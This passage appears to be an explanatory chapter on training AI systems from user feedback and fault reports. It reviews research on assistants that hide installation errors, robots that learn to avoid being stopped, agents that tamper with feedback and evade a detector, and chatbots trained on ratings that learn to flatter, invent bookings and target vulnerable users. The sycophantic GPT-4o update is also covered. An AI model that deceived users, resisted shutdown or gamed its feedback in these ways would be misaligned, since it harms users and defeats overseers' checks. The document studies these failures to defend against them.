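The audit shows that C has the most faults even though it has the fewest reports. The developer can also train on the audit results. If auditors inspect one in ten of the runs with no report and each fault they find carries a penalty of 10, an unreported fault brings an average penalty of 1, the same as a reported one. The average penalties per run for A, B and C are then 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, which equal their true fault rates, so training favors B.

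For this to work, the robot must be unable to tell which runs the auditors will inspect, or it could learn to be careful only in those. The auditors also need a better view than the owner. If they rely on a camera that doesn't show the back of the door, they too will conclude C is the safest policy.

Rare faults require large audits. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 runs, an audit of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of finding none. Software can check far more cases than people can, at least for text. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some conversations,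 Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution. In others, it wrote personal messages that users apparently sent word for word, and some later regretted it.

Ratings would not have led the developer to these conversations. Among the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, those flagged for moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. One would expect this if the noticing rate is low, because users can't report a distorted belief while they still hold it. But the flags record potential harm, which usually can't be confirmed from a conversation alone, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues also point out that some people may want to defer to the assistant.

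### Hidden errors and needless proof

Furniture hides the floor robot's faults, but a software assistant can control what its user sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software by typing commands. The user judges its work from a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages. If the log contains nothing about a program, either the assistant never tried to install it or the installation failed and the assistant hid the error.

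Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if they know about it and −8 if they don't, because they will lose more time later. If the assistant never tried, the outcome is worth 0. An empty log could mean either that the assistant never tried or that it hid a failure, so a user who believes the second with probability p will value the log at −8p. They will prefer it to an error message whenever p is below 5/8, even though the hidden failure is the worse outcome. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the assistant loses nothing by always suppressing them, and a user who trusts the log this much trains it to hide its failures.

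Lang and colleagues generalize this example. Let J be the average true return of a policy, meaning its total reward over a run, and let J_obs be the average return that the user would estimate from what they see. Each run may make the user overestimate the return by E⁺ or underestimate it by E⁻. Averaged over runs,

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Training on the user's comparisons maximizes J_obs. If the resulting policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either the user overestimates it more than the best policy (higher E⁺), which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less (lower E⁻), which they call overjustification.

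In overjustification, the system wastes effort proving that it did the work. In the paper's second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. A suspicious user takes this to mean that the assistant did nothing, so the assistant learns to print long logs that the user would prefer not to see. Similarly, a robot might push its box past the owner's chair to show that it is working.

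The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same course of events always looks the same to the user. It also assumes that people choose between options according to a formula like the one Jeon and colleagues use for switching off a robot. Lang and colleagues regard this as optimistic and expect real feedback to be at least as troublesome. The theorem doesn't show how quickly a system will reach such a policy, or how much worse than the best policy it will be.

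A learner could try to allow for what the user can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated users in four versions of the installation examples. Ordinary training never produced the best policy. Training with exact information about what the user would believe after each log produced it in three versions, although the researchers attribute one of these to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. Successful installations look the same with and without suppression, so no number of ratings of this kind can show how the user would value each of them. A real developer would also have to estimate each user's beliefs. Recording errors in a log that the assistant can't alter is probably easier.

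### When stops give the system a reason to avoid them

A stop button protects users only if the system doesn't learn to prevent them from using it. RLIF's penalty for takeovers directly gives the system an incentive to prevent them. Orseau and Armstrong show in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that being stopped can create the same incentive even without a penalty. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. A robot that could disable the button would also have a reason to do so.

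Whether a learner acquires this incentive depends on how it updates its estimates. Consider two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. After taking action a in situation s, receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, each moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), using the best available next action a′
- Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), using the next action a′ that the robot actually takes.

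Suppose the reward r is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10, and a forced stop is worth 0. If the owner stops the robot half the time, Sarsa's target averages 4.5, so Sarsa learns to avoid situations in which people stop it. Q-learning's target is 9 no matter how often the owner stops the robot. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change gives Sarsa the same property. When someone interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

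The proof for these algorithms assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a robot that never stops trying every action in every situation. The robot can't keep exploring this way if every press of the button takes effect, so the probability that a press works must start below 1 and approach 1 over time. Few owners would accept an emergency stop that sometimes fails while the robot is learning.

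Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, as Cursor's training of Tab does. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several learners, such as those in a fleet, and points out that interruptions may change the joint policy they learn.

A more basic difficulty for fault reports is that a safely interruptible robot learns nothing from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the task reward is already correct, but a developer collects stops because the reward leaves something out. The developer can keep stops out of the robot's own learning and have a person review the log afterwards. If the owner stopped the robot because it was about to dirty the rug, the reviewer adds a penalty for pushing the box over rugs. The robot could not avoid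 this penalty by preventing the stop, provided the reviewer also checks runs without stops.

### Asking about an action the system didn't take

A system can also raise its ratings by influencing the person who gives them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks whether its user is satisfied. It might learn to change the user's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. The paper's remedy separates the action the system takes from the action the user judges. In each situation, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the user about the other, and training uses the answer only to adjust the action it asked about.

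Suppose a robot can either clean the floor, which its owner rates 1, or play a tune, which she rates 0. The tune also puts her in a good mood, which adds 10 to her next rating. If she always rates the action the robot has just taken, cleaning gets 1 and the tune gets 10. Now suppose the robot takes each action half the time and asks her to rate an action chosen independently of the one it took. The tune then precedes half of her ratings of each action, so it raises both averages by 5. Cleaning averages 6 and the tune averages 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

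Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where an agent collected apples. The room stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent could change it by pushing the blocks. They tried Q-learning and a policy gradient algorithm, which adjusts the probability of each action directly.

| What the agent learned from | Runs with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
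| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of its own action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of its own action, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row couldn't alter its reward and so had no reason to tamper, which means its 6% rate is probably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from using approval at all. Approval, as in TAMER, already accounts for later consequences, so the agent had no reason to seek future chances to tamper.

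The detector, a neural network, had caught every case of tampering by an agent it had not been trained on. But training an agent against the detector favoured whatever the detector missed, as with the fault button. The agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of runs.

Decoupled approval has limits when applied to fault reports. It requires querying users, since the reports they volunteer are about things the system has already done. Users have to judge an action the system didn't take, which is harder than judging one it did. In the experiment, a program with access to accurate values gave the approval, and training took about 100 million steps, so the test doesn't show whether people could give enough good answers.

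The proof also assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all actions equally. This holds for the cheerful tune but not for an assistant that persuades its user that a particular false answer is true. The method also doesn't help with policy C, because an owner who doesn't know that the robot chips the paint behind the sofa will approve of its driving there, whether or not it has just driven there.

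### Training on users who can be misled

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what a language model learns from users who reward harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users in four kinds of conversation.

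| Setting | What users tended to reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Booking help, where the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Good news | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Therapy-like talk about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
| Advice on whether to do something risky | The conversation after they had done it and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers so that more users would do it |
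| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

In each round, Williams and colleagues collected conversations with the current model, selected those with the best and worst feedback, and trained the model on them with KTO. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The original model behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. Within a few rounds, the model was behaving harmfully, and its behaviour became more extreme. In one conversation, a chef recovering from heroin addiction was nervous about a critic's visit, and the trained model told him that a small dose was a great idea.

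The model's answers vary randomly, and KTO strengthens those that earned good ratings without searching for ways to mislead people, much as withdrawing reported robots favours policy C. The booking assistant also shows the hidden-error problem that Lang and colleagues describe, since users punished it for mentioning an error they couldn't see for themselves.

Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users who would do so. The model could read notes on each user's earlier conversations, which gave clues to their character. It learned to give harmful answers to the vulnerable 2% and appropriate ones to the rest. Two users described, in the same words, shouting at their staff and family. The model advised the independent one to explore the causes of his stress, but told the gullible one that his staff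 and family were weak and to blame. In further tests, where half the users were vulnerable, the model could also tell users apart by subtle differences in their messages, though sometimes slightly less well.

Targeting vulnerable users earns the highest rating because no single way of answering pleases both them and other users. It also makes random audits less effective. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random audit of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them, so auditors should sample people who might be at risk as well as users in general.

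As a safeguard, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations. It did improve scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, which could mislead a developer into thinking the model had become safer. Those tests often failed to detect the problem anyway; when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

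The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that trained against the harmful conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case. In one booking conversation, a user was considering a film festival but worried about reading subtitles, and the tool for looking up tickets failed. The model trained without a filter invented the ticket details. The model trained with a filter said that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first. The filter let this reply through because it looked like considerate advice. Like a user, a filter notices only some faults, and training can exploit the ones it misses.

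Williams and colleagues used simulated users, partly for ethical reasons, and wrote the instructions that made them reward harmful answers. The study therefore shows the effect of training on such feedback, but not how common such feedback is. The simulated conversations also ended before anyone arrived at a restaurant to find no table, when many real users would have complained. On the other hand, training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable, so the study may have missed forms of manipulation that take longer to work.

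### Waiting for the outcome

Many of the false bookings would earn bad ratings if users gave them after the trip. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested delayed ratings with a shopping chatbot. It knew the features of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them before deciding what to buy. Liang and colleagues scored the result as

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
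- −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed
- the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product was suitable.

A customer who paid £500 when a £400 product would have met their needs scored 0.8. When the chatbot trained on ratings customers gave right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily but the average score fell below zero, so on average customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three models had it.

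In the other condition, the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the conversation. The score rose during training and ended above zero, and the chatbot correctly told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. A language model simulated these outcomes, so there was no need to wait for real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence it. In an online study with human participants, the chatbot trained with hindsight also did better on objective results and satisfaction.

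Delaying ratings helps because it gives owners time to notice more faults, and they don't have to notice every one. Policy C loses to B once owners notice more than 26.7% of C's faults. But delay doesn't help with damage the owner never finds, and the delay may have to be long. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a transplant patient skipped a dose of medicine on the chatbot's advice and came back delighted. A rating the next day would have rewarded the advice more strongly than an immediate rating.

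Waiting also slows training. If Cursor released a new Composer every five hours, a rating given a week later would apply to a version more than 30 releases old. Developers could use quick ratings for routine updates and regularly compare them with outcomes to see whether the two were diverging.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and introduced more recent training data.

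Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery when combined with the others. The company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports training versions with each change removed, which would have been necessary to measure how much the ratings contributed.

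Test results before release generally looked good. The offline tests use fixed sets of prompts, and none of those used for release decisions tracked flattery. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B tests were a weak check because their measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that counts those ratings. The expert testers, whose evidence was more independent, had noticed that something was wrong.

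OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and by Sunday 27 April could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then announced in a post that problems such as deception or a poor personality could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised tests for flattery, an optional trial phase for volunteers, and more weight on hands-on testing. In its post from earlier that week, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training. It did not report in either post how well these changes worked.

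A developer could also cap the weight of user ratings. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher overall once w exceeds one third, so a cap of 0.2 would prevent this. But if the main reward gives both answers 0.8 because it can't detect the flattery, the flattering answer scores higher at any weight above zero. A cap works only when another part of the reward detects the fault. Meta's chatbot, for example, overused "bye" even at the lower weight on hearts.

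### Investigating before training

Some of these problems arise because a rating goes straight into the reward. A developer can instead treat it as a reason to investigate. An engineer reproduces the fault, looks for similar cases that nobody reported, and decides what the system did wrong before anyone writes a training label. Policy C produces 30 reports in 1,000 runs. If one of them leads an engineer to look behind the furniture, the engineer may find many of the 120 faults that owners missed. The new penalty can then apply to hitting furniture anywhere, so the robot gains nothing by doing it out of sight.

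A thumbs-down is more useful for choosing which conversations to read than as a reward. According to OpenAI, it usually means that something went wrong. But if ratings are used as a reward, their total has to rank every answer correctly, including flattering ones that nobody complained about.

No company could investigate 10,000 reactions a day by hand, so the developer would have to group similar reports and examine a few from each group. Software can do the grouping, but people should check some of the reports it sets aside as unimportant. Investigations also start only when somebody notices something, so they can't replace audits of runs that nobody reported.

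## Combining reports from many users

Once a developer confirms that a report describes a real fault, they must decide whose system to change. If an owner complains that her robot pushed a box over the rug, the developer could change only her robot, the robots in homes like hers, or every robot they have sold.

When a user reports a fault, changing only her robot can't annoy anyone else, and it suits matters of taste. But she then has to supply all the data herself, and most people supply too little, as Cobot's users did. Training a system separately for each user can also teach it which users it can safely mislead, as happened in the simulated therapy conversations. Changing every robot gathers data faster and protects owners who have not met the fault yet. But other owners may not share the complaint, just as most people who ask for a pasta recipe don't want a vegan one.

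A developer can also blend personal and shared data. Suppose an owner has judged an action n times and objected in a share c of cases, while owners of similar homes objected in a share g. A simple estimate of the chance that she will object next time is

(n·c + k·g) / (n + k),

where k sets how much evidence of her own it takes to outweigh the group's. If 10% of the group's judgements are objections to the robot entering a bedroom and k is 5, the estimate for her starts at 10%. It rises to 25% after one objection, 55% after five in a row and 82% after twenty. This is reasonable for mild preferences, but nobody should have to object five times to a robot that frightens their child. For serious complaints, one clear instruction should be enough.

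The developer can ask users whether a complaint should apply only to their own system or to others too. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a study of unwanted recommendations, notes that online services usually have separate controls for marking an item as unwanted and for reporting it as harmful. In one video dataset, people marked as unwanted some videos they had watched for a long time, so a developer can't reliably infer from viewing behaviour which videos are unwanted. A robot could likewise have one button for "not in my home" and another for "this is dangerous". The first would change only that owner's robot, and the second would send the report to an engineer, who would check whether other robots need the same change.

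### How an average hides ten people

Suppose a floor robot sprays a scented cleaner. Of 100 owners, 90 like the smell and 10 have asthma that the spray makes worse. If everyone rates the spray with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it gets 90% approval and the developer keeps it.

Suppose the smell is worth 1 to each owner who likes it and −20 to each owner with asthma. The average value is (90 − 200) / 100 = −1.1, so the owners as a group would be better off without the spray. The ratings don't show this because a thumbs-down from someone who can't breathe counts the same as one from someone who finds the smell a little strong.

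Asking users how bad the problem is would help, but it wouldn't always protect the minority. If the spray's harm to each owner with asthma is only 5, the average is +0.4, and a developer who maximizes the average will keep the spray and go on harming ten people. Switching it off in just those ten homes raises the average to 0.9, which is higher than leaving it on or switching it off in every home. A personal update works well here because one household's spray doesn't affect other households, but it wouldn't work for a car's speed on a public street, which affects other people.

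### What a pooled reward model learns

To switch off the spray in the right homes, the developer needs to know which ratings came from people with asthma. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information "hidden context" when it affects people's feedback but isn't in the model's input. Hidden context includes who gave each rating, what they were told to judge, and anything they could see that the system couldn't.

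One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. After training on everyone's comparisons, the chatbot mentions the grant less often. That saves most users a little time, but some low-income students no longer learn how they could afford college.

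Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what a reward model learns in such cases. They assume unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of options, and the standard training method, which uses the same kind of formula as the one for switching off a robot. They prove that the model then ranks the options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

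B(a) = average over all options b of P(a person prefers a to b).

This rule reduces the strength of each person's feelings to a ranking. For an owner with asthma, the scented spray can only rank last, whether it harms her by 5 or by 20. If people's disagreements are spread in the same way over every option, the rule still ranks the options by average value. It can rank them differently when disagreement is concentrated on a few options, as with the spray. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many it has.

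The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. Suppose the robot has a scented mode, an unscented mode and a noisy steam mode. Of 100 owners, 51 rank them in that order, and 49 prefer unscented to scented but also put steam last. The scented mode wins 51% of its comparisons with the unscented mode and all of those with steam, for an average of 75.5%. The unscented mode averages 74.5%, so the scented mode wins. If three of the 49 pretend to prefer steam to the scented mode, the scented mode's average drops to 74% and the unscented mode wins.

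### Learning a range of scores

The repair that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each option. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If a person prefers a to b, the loss is

−ln Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[σ(a)² + σ(b)²] ),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Contradictory judgements about an option lead the model to give it a large σ. A second version, the categorical model, gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. The developer can look more closely at options with widely spread scores, or train the system to be cautious by rewarding it for a low percentile of the distribution instead of the mean.

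They tested this on a public dataset of paired chatbot answers collected by Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but the reward model was not given the standard used for each pair. The test measured how often each model scored an answer produced by a jailbreak above a safe one, and how often it gave the higher score to the ordinary answer that raters had found more helpful.

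| Reward model, trained on all the data | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution made the models somewhat easier to fool until Siththaranjan and colleagues made them more cautious by scoring each answer at its first percentile. The cautious categorical model nearly halved the standard model's error on jailbreaks but lost two points of agreement on helpfulness. The distributions also showed that the data mixed two standards. In the first version, the answers themselves could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

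This was a favourable test, because each standard supplied half of the data. A group of ten owners in a hundred would be harder to detect. The model also learns from the same comparisons as before, so it can be used to detect disagreement about the spray but not to measure reliably how much harm the spray does. Scoring by the first percentile also comes close to giving any group larger than 1% a veto, even if its members are motivated by a grudge against the manufacturer rather than a health problem such as asthma. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

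### Who reports

So far, we have assumed that every owner gives one rating. In practice, some owners report constantly and most never report, so a few enthusiasts can outvote everyone else. A simple remedy is to limit the total weight of each person's reports, but this doesn't correct for the people who rarely report.

Inverse probability weighting corrects for differences in how often users report faults. If a person reports a fault with probability p, each of their reports stands for 1/p faults, so the developer estimates the total number of faults by adding up 1/p over all the reports.

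| | Wrong map in the app | Scratched door |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the problem | Enthusiasts | Ordinary owners |
| Times it happens | 40 | 300 |
| Chance of a report | 50% | 5% |
| Reports | 20 | 15 |
| Weight of each report | 2 | 20 |
| Weighted total | 40 | 300 |

By raw counts, the map looks like the bigger problem. After weighting, scratched doors turn out to be 7.5 times as common.

The weights are accurate only if the reporting probabilities are. If ordinary owners reported 2.5% of scratches, the same 15 reports would represent 600 scratched doors, and the developer would have missed half of them. The reports themselves would not reveal the mistake. To estimate the probabilities, the developer has to audit a random sample of runs, as before, but separately for each group. Large weights also magnify random variation. With 300 scratches and a 5% chance of a report each time, the number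 of reports typically varies by about four, which changes the estimate by about 75. A single accidental press adds 20 scratches that never happened. Weighting cannot account for people who never report, because they contribute no reports to weight.

When the developer knows the make-up of the whole population, they can weight by group instead. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, did this for a survey of American adults who use YouTube. They recruited 300 people online, but got too many respondents under 45 and too few over 65. They divided the answers into eight groups by age and gender, then weighted each group by its share of YouTube's adult users. This method doesn't require a reporting probability, but it assumes that respondents are like the rest of their group, which may not be true of retired people who take online surveys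 for money.

TikTok has used such corrections in a product. *USM* (2024) describes a model that learns from users' answers to surveys about videos and corrects for who responds and who saw each video. After the model's release, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the rate at which surveyed users called a video inappropriate by 2.06%. These are the company's own figures for the whole model, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

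### What YouTube's buttons do for the people who press them

A company can collect millions of reports from users and still change little for them. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation tested this on YouTube with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. From December 2021 to June 2022, they shared data on about 568 million recommendations.

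Mozilla assigned the study's volunteers to groups at random. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the user's history. In a control group, pressing it sent nothing. Research assistants then judged whether the videos in about 40,000 pairs were too similar. Each pair contained a rejected video and one that YouTube recommended later. According to *Meager and inadequate*, about 2.3% of later recommendations in the control group were too similar to a rejected video.

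Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that the most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of these bad recommendations. If that share applies to all recommendations, a user who would have seen 23 similar videos in the next 1,000 would still see 13. With "Not interested", which prevented 11%, they would still see about 20.

YouTube had told users on its help pages that there were "several ways to influence these recommendations" (Fortune, 2022). Its spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, replied that Mozilla's report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work". In the same statement, quoted in infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022), she added that viewers could block a video or channel. That is a narrower promise than blocking a topic, and Mozilla's data largely support it. The rejected channel accounted for 0.4% of recommendations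 in the control group and 0.1% among people whose button blocked the channel. So the button mostly worked as labelled, but many people expected it to do more. The experiment is not enough to support Mozilla's conclusion that YouTube isn't really interested in what users want.

Liu, Wu and Resnick ran a more controlled test in August 2022. They programmed 140 accounts to each watch 40 videos on one political or anti-religious topic, then try 40 times to get rid of that topic using a single method. Their results were very different from Mozilla's.

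| Signal | Similar videos prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu, Wu and Resnick) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a watched video | 12% | 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" was the weakest signal in Mozilla's study and the strongest in Liu, Wu and Resnick's. This is probably partly because the programmed accounts in the latter study rejected the same topic repeatedly and watched nothing else, whereas Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally. Liu, Wu and Resnick's percentages are also imprecise, because they used only five accounts for each method and topic and collected ten homepage recommendations from each. Neither study found much effect on the videos that YouTube suggests beside the one playing. Liu, Wu and Resnick found no significant reduction there, and Mozilla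 found the buttons it tested slightly less effective there than on the homepage.

In Liu, Wu and Resnick's survey, 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" button. Mozilla found that adding a more convenient button more than doubled how often people gave feedback. Among volunteers who gave feedback no more than 50 times, those with the extra button sent 50 signals per 1,000 videos, compared with 23 for those without it.

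An audit of TikTok shows that a user's later behaviour can override a report. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained an account to receive cooking videos and copied its viewing history to several new accounts. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". In a larger experiment with videos on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts marked a topic as unwanted for 200 videos and then began watching it again. In 5 of 15 runs, they received significantly more of it than accounts that kept marking it as unwanted. This happened in 11 of 15 runs when the accounts had previously skipped the videos instead of marking them.

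That may be right for someone who has rediscovered cooking but wrong for someone trying to give up gambling. A developer could ask users before letting their viewing override what they said. None of these audits measured whether one person's reports changed what anyone else saw. Kaplan and colleagues also caution that real people may get different results than their programmed accounts did.

### Why spam reports pool well

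Email providers face a similar problem but can make much better use of one person's report to help others. Gmail's users can mark a message as spam, phishing or not spam, and Google's *User report* explains that this trains the system to recognize similar messages. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022), by a Google product manager, describes filters that combine these reports with other evidence, such as the sender's network address and domain and whether the sender has proved its identity. Kumaran says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. This is Google's own figure for all its defences together, and he doesn't give the share of wanted messages blocked by mistake.

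Pooling suits spam because most recipients agree about it and the same message goes to many people. Suppose a fraudster sends a message to a million addresses, and 0.5% of the first 10,000 recipients report it. Those 50 reports could be enough to protect the other 990,000. There is no such consensus about recommended videos, because people's tastes differ. Spam reports are also easier to interpret, because each refers to a particular message and there is no delay curve to fit. The "not spam" button also lets users correct the filter when it blocks legitimate messages, while a robot with only a fault button has no equivalent.

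Even with email, users disagree about some messages. Some people want a shop's weekly newsletter and others report it as spam. Kumaran mentions plans to let users personalize their filtering further. A provider can block fraud for everyone and filter newsletters based on each recipient's history. Similarly, a robot maker could apply the same rule against hitting people to all users and adapt the rule about rugs to each user.

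### Hostile reports

If reports change a shared system, some people will send false ones to change it in their favour. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that users can change how a language model behaves for everyone by giving ordinary feedback, and urges developers to audit and filter feedback before training on it. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that public rankings of language models, which pool users' votes, are also highly vulnerable to manipulation.

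The easiest defence is to limit how often each account can report. Suppose 1,000 honest owners send one report each and ten hostile owners send 100 each. Half of the reports are hostile, but a limit of one per account reduces that share to about 1%. The limit does little against someone who can open a thousand accounts. A robot maker can make extra accounts expensive by tying each one to a purchased machine, but the maker of a free chatbot can't. The limit should apply only to training, so that the stop button still works every time an owner's robot runs into her.

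Developers can also give more weight to users whose earlier reports proved accurate. If engineers checked 20 of an owner's reports and confirmed 18, a standard estimate of her reliability is (18 + 1) / (20 + 2), or about 86%. Someone with no history starts at 50%. Engineers must check reports against what happened, not against other users' reports, or the ten owners with asthma will be rated less reliable for disagreeing with the other ninety. Patient attackers can still build a good record first, so developers need to cap any one person's weight. They also need to cap the weights that correct for rare reporting, because a new account that passes for an ordinary owner would otherwise count twenty times.

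A third defence is to look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden burst of similar reports from new accounts. But a burst may also mean that a software update has broken something, and honest reports from a minority of users look unusual too. The developer should therefore have a person review suspicious reports before using them in training.

Some training methods tolerate a limited amount of bad feedback. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) studies one such method and warns that it doesn't guarantee a safe product. If the developer allows for too little error, or starts from feedback that is already biased, the system may keep or even amplify its flaws.

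The developer can still catch whatever gets through by running tests before release that users' reports can't influence. They can train one version with a doubtful batch of reports and another without it and compare how the two behave, especially on subjects where someone would profit from a change. Releasing the update to a few users first limits the damage from anything the tests miss, provided the developer can quickly restore the old version.

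### People without a button

All these methods combine reports from users, but some side effects affect other people. For example, a car that drives fast through a puddle can get its passenger there on time but splash a pedestrian. The simulated user in the earlier driving task always knew when a pedestrian was nearby, but a real passenger may be looking at a phone and not notice.

Suppose a fleet of cars splashes 200 people at bus stops in a month. If passengers notice one splash in twenty and report half of those, the developer receives five reports. The pedestrians all noticed, but they can't report it because they don't have the app. If the developer knew that only one splash in forty produces a report, it could correct the count by weighting the passengers' reports, but it still wouldn't know how bad the pedestrians thought the splashes were.

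The simplest channel is a telephone number or web address on the outside of the vehicle, next to its identification number. A complaint with a time and place lets the developer find the moment in the car's log. If one pedestrian in ten reported problems this way, the developer would receive 20 reports instead of five. Cities already take complaints about roads and could pass on those about automated vehicles. For indoor robots, the developer needs to hear from guests, cleaners, children and the neighbours downstairs, and a button on the robot serves them better than one in the owner's app.

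These channels have their own selection problem, because people with time and confidence complain more. The developer should also look for harm that nobody reports, for example by searching the logs for fast driving through water near people and by asking a sample of people at bus stops what they think of it.

Someone must still decide how much the collected complaints should count. In the planner described earlier, the user chooses the slack, and a passenger in a hurry might allow none. Letting the user choose is fair when a side effect, such as dirt on her own rug, affects only her. If it affects strangers, the developer or a public authority should set a minimum slack that the user can't reduce.

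### What a report uploads

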